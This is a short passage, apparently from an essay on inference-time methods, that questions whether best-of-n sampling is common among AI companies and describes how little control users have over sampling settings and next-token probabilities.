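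Balashankar and colleagues say that developers rarely use an aligned model "as is". Their examples include step-by-step reasoning as well as best-of-n (drawing several answers and picking one), so the claim doesn't show that best-of-n is common among companies. Users who see a single answer can't tell how many the company drew.

Users have little control over sampling. Several leading models accept only their default sampling settings, and if the developer's interface also hides the next-token probabilities, most token-by-token steering is impossible. Users can still send the same request 16 times and score the replies themselves, because best-of-n needs only finished text, but they pay for all 16 replies and are selecting from a post-trained model. To do the same with a base model, they usually have to download one with published weights.
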